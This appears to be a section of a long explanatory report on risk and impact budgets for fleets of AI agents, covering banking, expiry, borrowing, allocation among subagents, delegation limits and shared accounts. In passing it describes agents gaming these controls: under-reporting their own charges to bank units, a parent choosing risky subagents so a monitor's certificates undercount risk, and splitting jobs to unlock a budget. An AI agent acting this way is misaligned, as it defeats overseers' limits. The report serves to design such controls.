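At the end of 2025, 1,023 million allowances were in circulation, 190 million above the lower threshold for withholding. Governments will therefore auction 190 million fewer allowances between September 2026 and August 2027.

The reserve can also destroy allowances. Since 2023, any it holds above a threshold have become invalid. Carbon Market Watch reports that this removed 2.5 billion allowances at the start of 2023 and another 270 million in January 2026. The threshold was originally the number of allowances auctioned in the previous year. The European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* explains that legislators replaced it with a fixed 400 million from 2024 to make the reserve more predictable.

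The Commission proposed in April 2026 to stop cancelling allowances, so that the reserve would have more to release if they became scarce. Carbon Market Watch objected that the market would probably remain oversupplied until at least 2031, and that the surplus would build up again. In October, negotiators agreed to keep cancelling allowances but raise the threshold for doing so to 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* records that the European Parliament backed the agreement in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. The new threshold takes effect once formally adopted.

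A company could copy this design for its agents. With a budget of 100 units a month, it might reduce the next month's allowance once total savings exceed 60 units, roughly the EU's proportion in 2024. If the agents had saved 75, it would subtract the excess 15 and issue only 85 new units. The agents would keep what they had saved, so they wouldn't rush to use it before losing it. But an agent that saved would also reduce the new allowance for every other agent, which the teams running those agents might resent.

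An operator adapting the European rules for agents would need to change two details. First, savings at the end of one year affect EU auctions from the following September, and agents could use up a large balance long before then. An operator could respond overnight instead. Second, the EU's thresholds are fixed numbers while its cap shrinks. Carbon Market Watch calculates that the threshold of 833 million allowances was 60% of the cap in 2024 but will be 112% in 2031. An operator that expects to change its budget should set the threshold as a share of that budget.

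Cancelling allowances also means the total is no longer fixed in advance. If firms save more, the reserve absorbs and cancels more allowances, and total emissions fall. This could be an advantage for an agent budget, because agents that have spare units for a long period can probably do their work with less.

### Allowance that expires

The simplest way to prevent large savings is to let unused units expire at the end of each month. But an expiring unit has no later use, so its shadow price falls to zero as the deadline approaches. If the agents have 20 units left on the last day, and the only remaining work brings 0.5 in task value per unit, doing it gains 10. If each unit does harm worth 5, the work also causes harm worth 100.

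US federal agencies have a similar problem, because they lose much of their money if they haven't committed it by the end of the financial year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), the economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that agencies' spending on purchases in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and that the information technology projects they bought that week had substantially lower quality ratings. Liebman and Mahoney attribute this to agencies holding money back in case something urgent comes up, then spending it on less valuable projects when nothing does. The Department of Justice could keep some of its unused technology money for later years, and its year-end projects did not show the same drop in quality.

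Agents that hold units back for emergencies would face the same choice at the end of the month. An agent trained to maximise task value within a limit has no reason to leave units unused, unless each unit it uses also lowers its reward. Civil servants may also fear that an underspent budget will be cut next year. An agent has no such fear by default, but the staff who run it might, if the company bases next month's budget on this month's use. No published experiment has measured whether agents rush to use an expiring impact budget, so the comparison with government spending is a prediction.

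A small penalty for each unit used, in addition to the limit, would reduce the waste. With a penalty of 1, the agents would skip work that brings 0.5 per unit, even when the units were about to expire. With a penalty of 5, they would do only work worth at least as much as the harm it causes.

Letting unused units expire makes cheating less rewarding. In Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory permit markets, banking made prices steadier, but participants broke the rules more often and emitted significantly more. One possible reason is that participants who hid emissions could keep the permits for later. The same could apply to an agent that reports its own charges. Even with plenty of units left, it would gain from under-reporting if it could save the extra units for later. This is another reason for the company to calculate charges itself.

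### Borrowing from someone who may not repay

A saved unit represents harm that the agents have already avoided, while a borrowed unit depends on the agents keeping a promise to avoid harm later.

The United Kingdom allows much less borrowing than saving. Its Climate Change Act 2008 sets five-year carbon budgets, and the government may carry any unused part of a budget forward to the next. It may also borrow from the next budget, but no more than 1% of it. Before doing either, it must get advice from the independent Climate Change Committee and consult the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under the same limit, the server agents could borrow at most one unit from the next month's budget of 100.

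Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 international climate treaty, a country that exceeded its limit in the first period had to make up the difference in the second, plus another 30%. This worked like a loan in which each unit borrowed reduced the later allowance by 1.3 units. A high rate doesn't help if the borrower can leave. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice in 2011 that it was leaving the treaty, and so never had to make the deduction.

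An agent can leave a budget scheme much more easily than a country can. Suppose an agent borrows 50 units from next month to finish moving the company's files, and the company shuts it down when the job is done. If the debt belongs to the agent, it disappears, and a replacement can start with a full allowance. Assigning the debt to a shared account preserves it, but leaves other agents with 50 fewer units because of something they didn't do. Even then, a manager who needs next month's work done can raise the total allowance, which cancels the debt without preventing any harm.

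Debts can also grow if agents can repay them by borrowing again. If agents use 110 units every month out of a budget of 100, and repay each borrowed unit with 1.25 the next month, they owe 12.5 units after one month, 28 after two and 416 after ten. By then the debt is more than four months' budget, and the operator will probably forgive it. The operator therefore needs to set a firm limit on the debt as well as an exchange rate.

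Some borrowing may still be worthwhile. If the agents are two units short of finishing a database move, stopping halfway could do more harm than continuing. The company could allow a loan of a few units to finish such a task, record it in an account that outlasts the agent, and deduct the repayment automatically at the start of the next month. A larger increase, such as for an emergency, should require a person's approval.

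### Limiting how much agents can save

An operator has several options between letting all unused allowance expire and letting agents save without limit. A ceiling limits the total savings agents can hold. Decay removes a share of the savings each month. Overlapping windows limit use over every stretch of a given length, such as any three consecutive months, so a quiet month leaves room for a busy one soon afterwards but not a year later.

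The table applies each rule to a budget of 100 units a month. It shows the most the agents could use in December if they had used 60 units a month since January, and the most they could use if they had used none.

| Rule | Most in December after using 60 a month | Most in December after using none |
|---|---|---|
| Unused units expire each month | 100 | 100 |
| Savings ceiling of 50 units | 150 | 150 |
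| Half of all savings disappear each month | 140 | 200 |
| At most 300 units in any three consecutive months | 180 | 300 |
| Unlimited saving | 540 | 1,200 |

These figures, and the advantages and drawbacks below, follow from arithmetic. The only comparisons of such rules on agents are simulations of how often a fleet's budget should renew, which a later section describes.

Unlimited saving allows by far the largest burst. Agents that had been careful for most of the year could cause more than five months' worth of disruption in December without breaking a rule. A large balance could also allow a single disastrous plan that would have exceeded any monthly budget. The adjustable price in Calibrated Collective Oversight has a similar weakness, because a long run of harmless steps can allow a run of harmful ones.

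A savings ceiling limits bursts more tightly than the other two options, at least for agents that have been idle for a long time. Once agents reach the ceiling, they lose any further unused units, just as if those units had expired. In the example, this happens in the second month, and from then on the agents have the same reason to waste units as a government department near the end of its fiscal year.

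With decay, savings lose value gradually instead of expiring all at once. If half of all savings disappear each month and a unit will be worth 5 next month, saving one now is worth only 2.5, before any discounting. The agents will therefore do work this month that brings 3 per unit, even though the same unit could have brought 5 next month without decay. This causes a little waste all the time, whereas a deadline causes a lot at once. A lower rate of decay would reduce the waste but allow larger bursts.

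Overlapping windows solve a problem that monthly budgets have even without saving. If a budget of 100 units renews at midnight on the first of the month, agents can use 100 units late in the evening and another 100 after midnight, so customers face two months' disruption in a few hours. A limit of 100 units in any 30 days prevents this, because each unit becomes available again only 30 days after agents use it. It also removes the shared deadline that could prompt agents to rush to use up their allowance. But longer windows can make a spike in use recur. Under the three-month rule in the table, agents that use 180 units in December can use only 60 in January and 60 in February, and then 180 again in March.

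The best choice depends on how timing affects the harm. A quiet Monday doesn't help a database answer more queries on Tuesday, so the company should allow no saving for database load and use a very short window. A ceiling on savings suits customers' patience, which recovers only up to a point. Timing hardly matters for lost files, so saving does little harm as long as something else prevents a disaster.

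For that last case, the company could limit use instead of savings. Agents could keep every unused unit but use no more than 150 in any month. Unused units would not expire, so the agents would have little reason to waste them, and the largest burst would be the same as with a savings ceiling of 50. The balance could still grow large enough for the agents to use 150 units a month for a long time. Before that happened, the company should check whether they had saved for a tighter future budget, as the power stations did, or whether the budget had been too generous from the start.

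## Dividing the budget among subtasks and subagents

Without a limit, task A (moving files) would use 100 units this month and task B (closing old user accounts) would use 60, but the total budget is 100. If both tasks have to happen this month, saving and borrowing don't help, and the company must decide how many units each task gets.

### Making the last unit equally valuable

An equal split gives each task 50 units. At that point an extra unit would bring 5 to task A and only 1 to task B, so moving a unit from B to A gains about 4. Each further move gains a little less, and moving units stops paying when an extra one is worth the same to both tasks:

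10 − 0.1*a* = 6 − 0.1*b*, where *a* + *b* = 100

The solution is 70 units for task A and 30 for task B. An extra unit is then worth 3 to either task, so 3 is the shadow price of the budget.

| Division | Task A | Task B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A takes what it wants first | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Task B takes what it wants first | 40 | 60 | 500 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 550 |
| In proportion to what each would use without a limit | 62.5 | 37.5 | 584 |
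| Equal value for the last unit | 70 | 30 | 590 |

The general rule is to give each unit to the task where it is worth most, until the budget is gone. Some tasks may get nothing. If the budget were only 40 units, task A would get all of them, because its 40th unit is worth as much as task B's first.

To apply the rule, the company has to know how much value an extra unit would add to each task, which is different from knowing how important each task is. Small errors in the allocation lose little value. In this example, misplacing *d* units loses 0.1*d*², so giving task B 40 units instead of 30 lowers the total value from 590 to 580. But if the team running task B exaggerated the value of its first unit, reporting 12 instead of 6, it would get 60 units, which is all it could use, and the total value would fall to 500.

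Whoever sets the total can also use the shadow price. If each unit does harm worth 5 and the last unit adds only 3 in value, the budget is too large. The right total would be 60 units, with 50 for task A and 10 for task B.

The rule can fail when a task's value doesn't rise smoothly. Suppose a third task, converting an old database, brings 300 if it gets 60 units and nothing if it gets fewer. Its first unit adds no value, so a company handing out units one at a time would never start it. But giving it 60 units and task A the other 40 would bring 620, more than the 590 from the best division without it. For tasks like this, the company has to compare the total value of different ways to divide the whole budget.

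### Tasks whose needs change along the way

The company may not know at the start of the month how many files will turn out to be awkward. Boutilier and Lu, in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2016), deal with this kind of uncertainty in online advertising, where one pool of money pays for adverts to many customers. Their budgeted Markov decision process extends the constrained version, which finds the best policy for one fixed limit. It calculates *V*(*s*, *b*), the most value a task in state *s* can be expected to bring with a budget of *b*, for every *b* at once. Dividing the pool *B* then means choosing the budgets *b*ᵢ that

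maximise Σ *V*(*s*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ), subject to Σ *b*ᵢ ≤ *B*

Boutilier and Lu prove that *V* is concave in the budget, so each extra unit adds no more than the one before. This holds even for jobs that can't be usefully divided, because the agent may choose at random. Suppose an agent can skip a conversion, do half of it for 10 units and a value of 2, or finish it for 20 units and a value of 10. With 10 units, it does better to toss a coin between skipping and finishing, which on average uses 10 units and yields a value of 5. Randomizing would also let the 60-unit database job share a smaller budget. But the limit then holds only on average, so an operator that needs it to hold every month can't use this method.

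Because *V* is concave, a greedy method finds the best division. It divides each task's budget into blocks, ranks all the blocks by value per unit, and allocates them in that order until the budget runs out. If the company uses blocks of 10 units, task A's blocks bring 9.5, 8.5, 7.5 and so on per unit, and task B's bring 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 and so on. The ten best blocks are seven from task A and three from task B, which gives the same division as before, 70 units for A and 30 for B.

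Boutilier and Lu tested the method on 1,000 simulated customers, spread over 12 stages of interest in a product. Greedy division brought 8% to 13% more value than equal shares:

| Total budget | Value with equal shares | Value with greedy division |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36,997 | 39,819 |
| 2,000 | 40,312 | 44,560 |
| 5,000 | 47,142 | 53,178 |
| 10,000 | 53,774 | 58,357 |

In another set of simulations, where all the customers started at the same stage, the policy overspent the total in 13 of 30 runs, once by 11.7%, because it kept to its budget only on average. Boutilier and Lu then had the program redivide the remaining budget at every step. Spending stayed within the total in all 100 runs, and the value was about the same or slightly higher. Holding each customer strictly to an initial share brought only a third to a half of the value, because the program could not move money to the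 customers who turned out to be promising.

In a larger model built from a real advertiser's records, redistributing the budget again prevented overspending but brought 10% to 12% less value than the original policy, and less than equal shares did. Strict individual limits reduced the value very little there, because the adverts had little influence on what customers did. All of these budgets were for money, and in the model, tasks affect one another only through the shared pool. Server tasks often affect one another in other ways. For example, moving a folder can lock out the people whose accounts another agent is checking.

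Equal shares can also make a job impossible. For example, two server agents might get 10 units each when one needs at least 14 to finish and the other needs 3. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) gives the example of a search and rescue mission where one robot must enter a dangerous area while the others stay in safe ones. The planner calculates the risk of each robot's safest route. If a robot's share is too small for even that route, the planner transfers risk allowance from robots that have some to spare. Another version sets a price on risk and lets each robot decide how much to use, similar to the trading covered in a later section.

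### Tasks that create more tasks

An agent that moves the company's files might start a subagent for each department, and some of those might start subagents of their own. If the company knows the whole structure in advance, it can calculate how to divide the budget. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) does this for risk with dynamic programming, which combines solutions to smaller parts of the problem. More often, the company can't know the structure in advance because it depends on what the agents find.

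Under the usual rule, an agent can give its subagents only what it has. If the agent in charge of task A has 70 units, it might keep 10 and give 20 to each of three subagents, which divide their 20 in the same way. However many subagents are added, all the agents together can't hold more than 70 units. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies this rule to tokens and other resources, and returns whatever a finished subagent has left to a shared pool. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, treats the allowance as a loan. It refuses a loan larger than the parent's balance and returns the loan to the parent when the subagent retires.

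In 50 trials with three agents researching a topic together, Ye and Tan found that the agents' shares of the budget never added up to more than the total. One agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens still used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor, like Docker's tool, checks usage only between calls.

A more basic problem is that a parent agent has to divide the allowance when it has the least information. It may start ten subagents to look for ways of moving a difficult folder and use only one of their plans. If each subagent needs its own allowance from the start, nine of the ten shares go unused while the search continues.

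### Charging for authority to act

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, September 2026) proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, which waits to draw on the shared budget until a subagent gets authority to do something that could cause the specified harm. Wang calls this step activation. Until then, the subagent explores in a sandbox, an environment where outside controls make that harm impossible, such as a copy of the company's code with no network connection. A subagent can draft a bank transfer in the sandbox but needs activation to send it. Reading confidential data may also count as activation if the company fears a leak.

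The budget in this scheme is a probability, unlike the 100 units in the running example. The company names a catastrophe, such as destroying the customer database, and chooses δ, the chance of it that it will accept over a whole job. A program called the governor, which the agents can't alter, handles each request to act:

1. It records who is asking and exactly what for, so that the subagent can't change the request afterwards.
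2. It rejects anything that the company's fixed rules forbid.
3. It obtains a certificate *a*, an upper limit on the chance that this action causes the catastrophe, given everything known so far.
4. If *a* is more than the remaining budget, it refuses or asks for a narrower request.
5. Otherwise it deducts *a* and authorises the action once, in a single operation that no other request can interrupt.

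A subagent that the parent discards before it acts uses none of the risk budget. Once a subagent has been able to act, the charge remains even if nothing went wrong, and trying again requires a new certificate and a new charge. A person's approval doesn't bypass the governor.

Wang proves that the chance of any catastrophe during the job is at most δ. Let *H*ᵢ be the event that the *i*th authorised action causes one, and *a*ᵢ its charge. The proof adds up probabilities in three steps:

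1. The chance that at least one of *n* actions causes a catastrophe is at most P(*H*₁) + … + P(*H*ₙ). This is true whether or not the actions are independent, because the sum only counts overlaps more than once.
2. P(*H*ᵢ) is the average, over everything that might have happened before action *i*, of the chance of catastrophe given that history. The certificate says that this chance is at most *a*ᵢ in every history, so P(*H*ᵢ) is at most the average of *a*ᵢ.
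3. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore at most the average of *a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ. The governor never lets this total exceed δ, so its average can't exceed δ either.

The argument works for every *n*, so the tree can grow to any size and in any direction. For example, with δ at 5%, the governor might authorise a first repair at a charge of 1%. The next repair has a charge of 2% or 4%, with equal probability, depending on how the first one goes. The average second charge is 3%, so the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1% + 3% = 4%, and the total charge is at most 5% in either case.

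The guarantee covers only one job. If a company ran 100 independent jobs, each with a 5% chance of catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be almost certain. An operator running many jobs would therefore have to apply δ to the whole month's work.

If the charges and everything else stay the same, charging at activation never rules out a plan that charging at the start would have allowed, because only some of the subagents that start go on to act. Wang used a simulation to estimate the value of this flexibility. In each of 200,000 episodes, a parent chose among candidate solutions using scores with random errors. Each candidate carried a computing penalty of 0.004, on a scale where quality runs from 0 to 1. The risk budget was 5%, and the charge per subagent was 1%.

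| | Charge at the start | Charge at activation |
|---|---|---|
| Most candidates the risk budget allows | 5 | no limit |
| Best number of candidates | 5 | 14 |
| Average quality minus computing cost | 0.6971 | 0.7372 |

The gain is 5.75%. Wang chose the number of candidates using half of the episodes and measured the result on the other half, so the gain doesn't come from overfitting. But the simulation contained no language models, and the rival method was at a severe disadvantage because discarded subagents never returned their shares. Under a rule like those in *L3M* and *Agent Contracts*, a parent could try five candidates, keep the best, and use the four returned shares to try four more. It would reach 14 candidates in four rounds, so charging at activation would mainly save time.

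The scheme also leaves some gaps for other mechanisms to fill. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats Wang's charge as one part of a wider system that also covers agents that are replaced, copied or restored to an earlier version. Without that coverage, restoring an agent from a backup might bring back allowance it had already used.

### When the risky branches are the ones selected

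The proof requires each certificate to be correct for the subagents that actually get authority, and being correct on average across all candidates is not enough. In Wang's example, half of the candidate subagents are harmless, and each of the others would cause a catastrophe with probability 2*r*. A monitor that can't tell them apart reports a risk of *r* for each, which is right on average. But the parent has information that the monitor lacks, and picks only from the second group. Each subagent that acts therefore has a risk of 2*r*, twice what the governor deducts.

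With *r* at 1%, the governor would authorise five such subagents and count the 5% budget as fully used. If their failures were independent, the actual chance of a catastrophe would be 9.6%.

A parent can select this way without malice. A subagent that proposes to edit the live database directly may well have the fastest plan, and a parent that selects for speed will pick it. Parents may also pass difficult cases upwards for authorisation and settle the easy ones in the sandbox. In a tree with several levels, each level can filter again.

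The certificate therefore has to account for whatever the parent used to choose a subagent. An operator could do this by testing the monitor only on subagents that parents had selected under the same rules as in real work. Wang suggests checking the monitor separately within fixed categories of request, but doesn't show how to obtain valid certificates, and warns that a change in the work or a deliberate attack could invalidate them. Obtaining valid certificates is the weakest part of the scheme, and is even harder for very rare catastrophes, because a company would need thousands of comparable cases to tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

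### When authority multiplies

Subagents with authority can start subagents that get authority in turn. Wang models this in the way that epidemiologists model infections. If each authorised agent starts *m* candidates on average, and each candidate gets authority with probability *s*, the reproduction number for authority is

*R* = *m* × *s*

An agent can start many candidates and still have a low *R*, as long as few of them get authority. Wang calculated the chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere in the tree when each authorised agent causes one with probability 0.5%. The last column gives the same chance if each agent is 500 times safer. Its middle figure follows from Wang's approximation for *R* = 1.

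| *R* | Share authorised if each agent starts 3 candidates | Chance of catastrophe at 0.5% per agent | Chance at 0.001% per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 33% | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 47% | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When *R* is below 1, the chain of authority dies out quickly. The average number of authorised agents is 1/(1 − *R*), which is 2.5 when *R* is 0.6, and 2.5 times 0.5% is 1.25%, close to the 1.23% in the table. When *R* is 1.4, there is a 51% chance that the chain never ends. An endless chain has unlimited opportunities to fail, so it will eventually cause a catastrophe, however careful each agent is.

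Companies should not expect these exact figures, because real jobs end and a governor would stop authorising agents once the budget ran out. The calculation also assumes that agents fail independently, but agents built on the same model may share a flaw, as the next section discusses. Wang recommends using the model as a diagnostic. An operator can count how many further agents each authorised agent brings into action (*R*), and a number near 1 is a warning that the budget will run out early. If each authorisation has a charge of 1% and the budget is 5%, average use stays within the budget only when *R* is at most 0.8.

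Wang also uses a price for risk to work out how many subagents to authorise when agents have different roles. It works like the price of 3 in the running example. If authorising a first subagent would bring a benefit of 8 per unit of risk, a second 5 and a third 2, then at a price of 3 the parent should authorise two. The calculation keeps risk within the budget only on average, so the price can guide the agents' choices but can't replace the governor.

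### Limits that shrink with each handover

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) takes a more restrictive approach. When an agent delegates work, the subagent's limits can be the same as its parent's or lower, but never higher. These limits include a ceiling on "blast radius", a score for how much damage an agent could do, as well as limits on the number of irreversible effects and how many times agents may delegate. The subagent also inherits the amount its parent has already used, so an agent close to its ceiling can't escape it by delegating.

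The company scores each resource from 0 to 1, weighting the number of people and systems affected at 0.4, irreversibility at 0.4 and the sensitivity of the data at 0.2. An agent may use a resource only if the resource's score is no more than the agent's ceiling minus what it and the agents above it have already used. By default, each handover multiplies the ceiling by 0.7. The table uses Muruaga's illustrative scores and assumes that the first agent has a ceiling of 1 and no agent has used anything yet.

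| Agent | Ceiling | Most damaging resource within reach |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1.00 | Production database (0.88) |
| Its subagent | 0.70 | Shared team document (0.40) |
| The next one down | 0.49 | Shared team document (0.40) |
| The one after that | 0.34 | One user's calendar entry (0.14) |

Muruaga proves that no agent in a chain can reach anything that the agent above it couldn't. A subagent has the same permissions as its parent or fewer, its ceiling is no higher, and the amount already used is no lower. It therefore has no more left to use than its parent had, and the same holds at every further handover. A prototype gave the expected result in all 99 test scenarios, in which agents passed work on two to eight times.

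This limits what an attacker can do by taking over a subagent deep in the chain, which is Muruaga's main concern, but it doesn't limit the total damage. The theorem compares each agent only with the one above it, not with its siblings, so a parent with a ceiling of 1 could start ten subagents with ceilings of 0.7 each. Unless all ten draw on the same running account, they could together do several times the damage their parent could. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, make the same point about narrowing permissions in general, because two subagents can hold the same narrow permission when only one of them may use the last unit of budget.

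Shrinking ceilings can also leave the agent that does the work with too little authority. In many jobs the first agent only plans, and a specialist several steps down does the work. At the default factor of 0.7, a ceiling of 1 shrinks to 0.17 after five handovers, too little for even a shared document. Progressive Risk Vesting instead lets a subagent at any depth have authority if its plan is good enough and the budget covers it. A company could use both kinds of limit, with a shared total to control how much harm the agents do together and a ceiling for each agent to control how much it could do before someone noticed. Muruaga's theorem would still hold if the ceiling stayed the same at each handover.

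### Holding some back

All these methods need some budget left when a new subtask appears. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives the steps of a job one shared budget and checks whether a cautious estimate of the next step's risk is within what remains. This method adapts well to unexpected events, but the early steps can use up the whole budget. Ye and Tan typically reserve 10% to 15% of the total for unexpected needs, but they don't test whether that is the right amount.

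The rule for dividing the budget between known tasks also covers unknown ones, if the company can guess how likely they are. Suppose task A has to run now, and task B will turn up later in the month with probability *q*. If task B never comes, the reserve expires. The company should add to the reserve until the last unit is worth as much to task A now as it is expected to be worth to task B later. With a reserve of *r* units, task A gets 100 − *r*, so

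10 − 0.1(100 − *r*) = *q*(6 − 0.1*r*), which gives *r* = 60*q*/(1 + *q*)

| Chance that task B turns up | Best reserve |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 units |
| 20% | 10 units |
| 33% | 15 units |
| 50% | 20 units |
| 100% | 30 units |

In this example, a reserve of 10% to 15% is right if the chance of task B is between a fifth and a third. At a chance of 50%, the best reserve gives an expected value of 530, compared with 500 for no reserve. The company can reserve more if task A can use the leftovers. If task A could pause after 70 units and take the other 30 at the end of the month, holding back 30 would only delay task A, however unlikely task B was.

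Often the company can't even list the tasks that might turn up. The same problem arises with privacy budgets. When a company trains models on people's data, each model may leak a little about them. Differential privacy puts a mathematical upper limit on each leak, and the limits for successive models add up. Leaks can't be undone, so *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheduler that locks the whole budget at first and releases 1/*N* of it as each of the first *N* tasks arrives. The scheduler serves the smallest requests first and gives each task either everything it asked for or nothing.

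With 100 units and *N* set to 10, each new task releases 10 units. If the first task asks for 15, it has to wait. A second task arrives asking for 5 and releases another 10, so 20 units are available. The second task gets its 5 and the first gets the other 15. Luo and colleagues prove that any of the first *N* tasks that asks for no more than its share gets it immediately, because it releases at least as much as it needs. They also prove that a task can't gain by misstating its needs, since asking for more moves it down the queue and asking for less leaves it unable to run. In their tests, this method let more tasks run than existing methods did, with slightly longer waits.

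The method has drawbacks for impact budgets. It ranks jobs by size and ignores their value, so a trivial job that needs 5 units goes ahead of an important one that needs 15. If only six jobs arrive during the month, 40 units stay locked. Another version avoids this by releasing the budget steadily over time, but it gives weaker guarantees. Agents could also exploit the shares more easily than the data scientists Luo and colleagues had in mind, because an agent can split one job into ten subtasks within seconds. If each subtask counted as a new arrival, that job would release the entire budget and could use all of it. The company should release one share for each job that a person requests, however many subagents work on it.

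## Keeping one account for many agents

Agents can each stay within their own limits and still do serious damage together, as happened when three restarts brought down the web shop. To prevent this, an operator has to keep one account for all the agents and count the combined effects of their actions against it.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. One AI, Alice, works out the x-coordinate for aiming the laser, and another, Bob, works out the y-coordinate. Each AI must have a low impact in the case where the other is switched off, and cares only about that case. If either is off, the other's coordinate changes almost nothing, because the laser will miss without both coordinates. In fact both AIs are on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

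Here the joint effect is intended, as a way to get useful work out of AIs that would otherwise avoid doing anything important. But two AIs could pass the same test while aiming the laser at a city. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, and call this a patch for one problem. This might stop AIs from planning a joint effect, but it wouldn't stop effects from combining by accident, since the laser depends on the same kind of indifference.

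Certifying agents one by one can't solve the problem either, because no list of approved agents can allow every safe pair and exclude every dangerous one. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove this in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* with an example of four agents. Sender 1 sends the number 1 and sender 2 sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it receives a 1, receiver 2 does so if it receives a 2, and both otherwise stop. All four agents are harmless alone. Sender 1 is also safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 with receiver 1. But a list that allows both of these safe pairs must include all four agents, so it also allows sender 1 to work with receiver 1, which is dangerous.

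*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) gives a more ordinary example. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor causes no problem, but several at once block the corridor for human workers.

A running total reflects interactions like this one only if the number of units counted for an action depends on what other agents are doing at that moment. The server company might count restarting a machine as 1 unit while the other two are up, 3 units while one of them is down, and 30 units while both are down.

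### Reserving before acting

*The Irreversibility Budget*, by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, works out in detail how a fleet of agents could share an account. A program that the agents can't alter looks up the charge for each action, which is the 95th-percentile loss introduced earlier. There are accounts at three levels: the agent, the workflow it belongs to, and the owner of the whole fleet. Each action goes through two of the following steps, starting with the first:

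1. Reserve. Before the agent acts, the program checks the charge against all three accounts. If any of them would exceed its limit, the program refuses. Otherwise it sets the amount aside in all three at once.
2. Confirm. When the agent has acted, the reserved amount becomes a charge.
3. Cancel. If the agent abandons the action, the reserved amount becomes available again. The design also allows a refund if someone successfully undoes the action.

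Without the first step, two agents could both see 5 units left, and both take an action with a charge of 4.

Suppose the server company has 100 units for the month, lets task A and task B use up to 70 each, and lets each agent use up to 20. An agent working on task A requests an action that would use 6 units.

| Account | Limit | Confirmed | Reserved | Total with the new action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
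| The agent | 20 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Task A | 70 | 50 | 10 | 66 |
| The company | 100 | 80 | 15 | 101 |

The agent and its task both have room, but the company doesn't, so the program refuses the request. If another agent then cancels a reservation of 5 units, the same request will succeed. The company's account matters here because the limits for the two tasks add up to 140. If they added up to 100, the tasks could never overdraw the company's account, but neither task could use what the other left unused.

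The bookkeeping is fast. In a test on one computer, reserving and confirming a charge at all three levels took 2.6 microseconds. That test kept the accounts in memory, whereas a real system would have to save every charge in case of a crash. If the agents ran on many computers, those computers would also have to agree on the balance. Otherwise, agents could spend the same units twice, and the account would record the harm without limiting it. An operator would also have to decide whether agents should stop when the computers lose contact.

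### Fifty agents and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea on their simulated fleet of fifty purchasing agents. Each manages one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, and the owner tolerates a total loss of $250,000 per trading day. The simulation divides the day into 1,000 steps. Normally each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step, so the fleet proposes about 25 a day. An alert about rising prices raises this chance to 5% for 50 steps, which adds about 125 orders. A typical order is worth about $15,000.

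When limits applied only to single orders, every purchase was approved, and losses exceeded the owner's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit. With the shared account, no run exceeded the limit, and losses averaged 48% of it. Losses were this low because each order was charged at 52% of its value, about twice the average loss on an order.

The difference grows with the fleet:

| Number of agents | Loss with limits on single orders | Loss with a shared account |
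|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the owner's limit | about 0.48 of the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | about 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 times | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 times | about 0.48 |

Most of this growth occurs because a thousand agents place twenty times as many orders as fifty do, while the simulation kept the owner's limit at $250,000. An owner with a thousand agents might well tolerate larger losses. Still, a limit on single orders does not depend on the number of agents, so somebody would have to tighten it every time the fleet grew.

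A simpler safeguard is a circuit breaker that stops all the agents once losses reach the limit. The final loss was only 1.03 times the limit when the breaker detected losses immediately, but 2.2 times the limit when it detected them 50 steps late, because the agents kept ordering in the meantime.

The shared account also limits losses better when an attacker splits one large transfer into many small ones, although it doesn't detect the theft. The limits on single orders let through an entire transfer of $1.5 million. The shared account let through $459,000 however finely the attacker divided the transfer, because charges depend on the value moved, not the number of orders. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000.

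### What the limit costs

In these simulations, the shared account let through all routine orders before the alert, but only 14% of the orders that the alert prompted. By then the agents had used up the budget and had to wait for it to renew before placing even routine orders. The simulations did not include refunds, so real agents might not have to wait as long.

Raising the account's limit to twice the tolerated loss leaves almost no margin for bad luck, even though a full account at the original limit corresponds to only about half that loss. At the higher limit, a full account corresponds to an expected loss of 0.96 of what the owner tolerates, and the fleet overdrew in up to 33% of runs. Halving the original limit still let through 93% of routine orders, so a small budget mainly restricts sudden bursts.

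Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried several ways to protect ordinary work. When one workflow tried to use the whole budget, a second could complete only 48% of its work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the budget let the second complete 89%.

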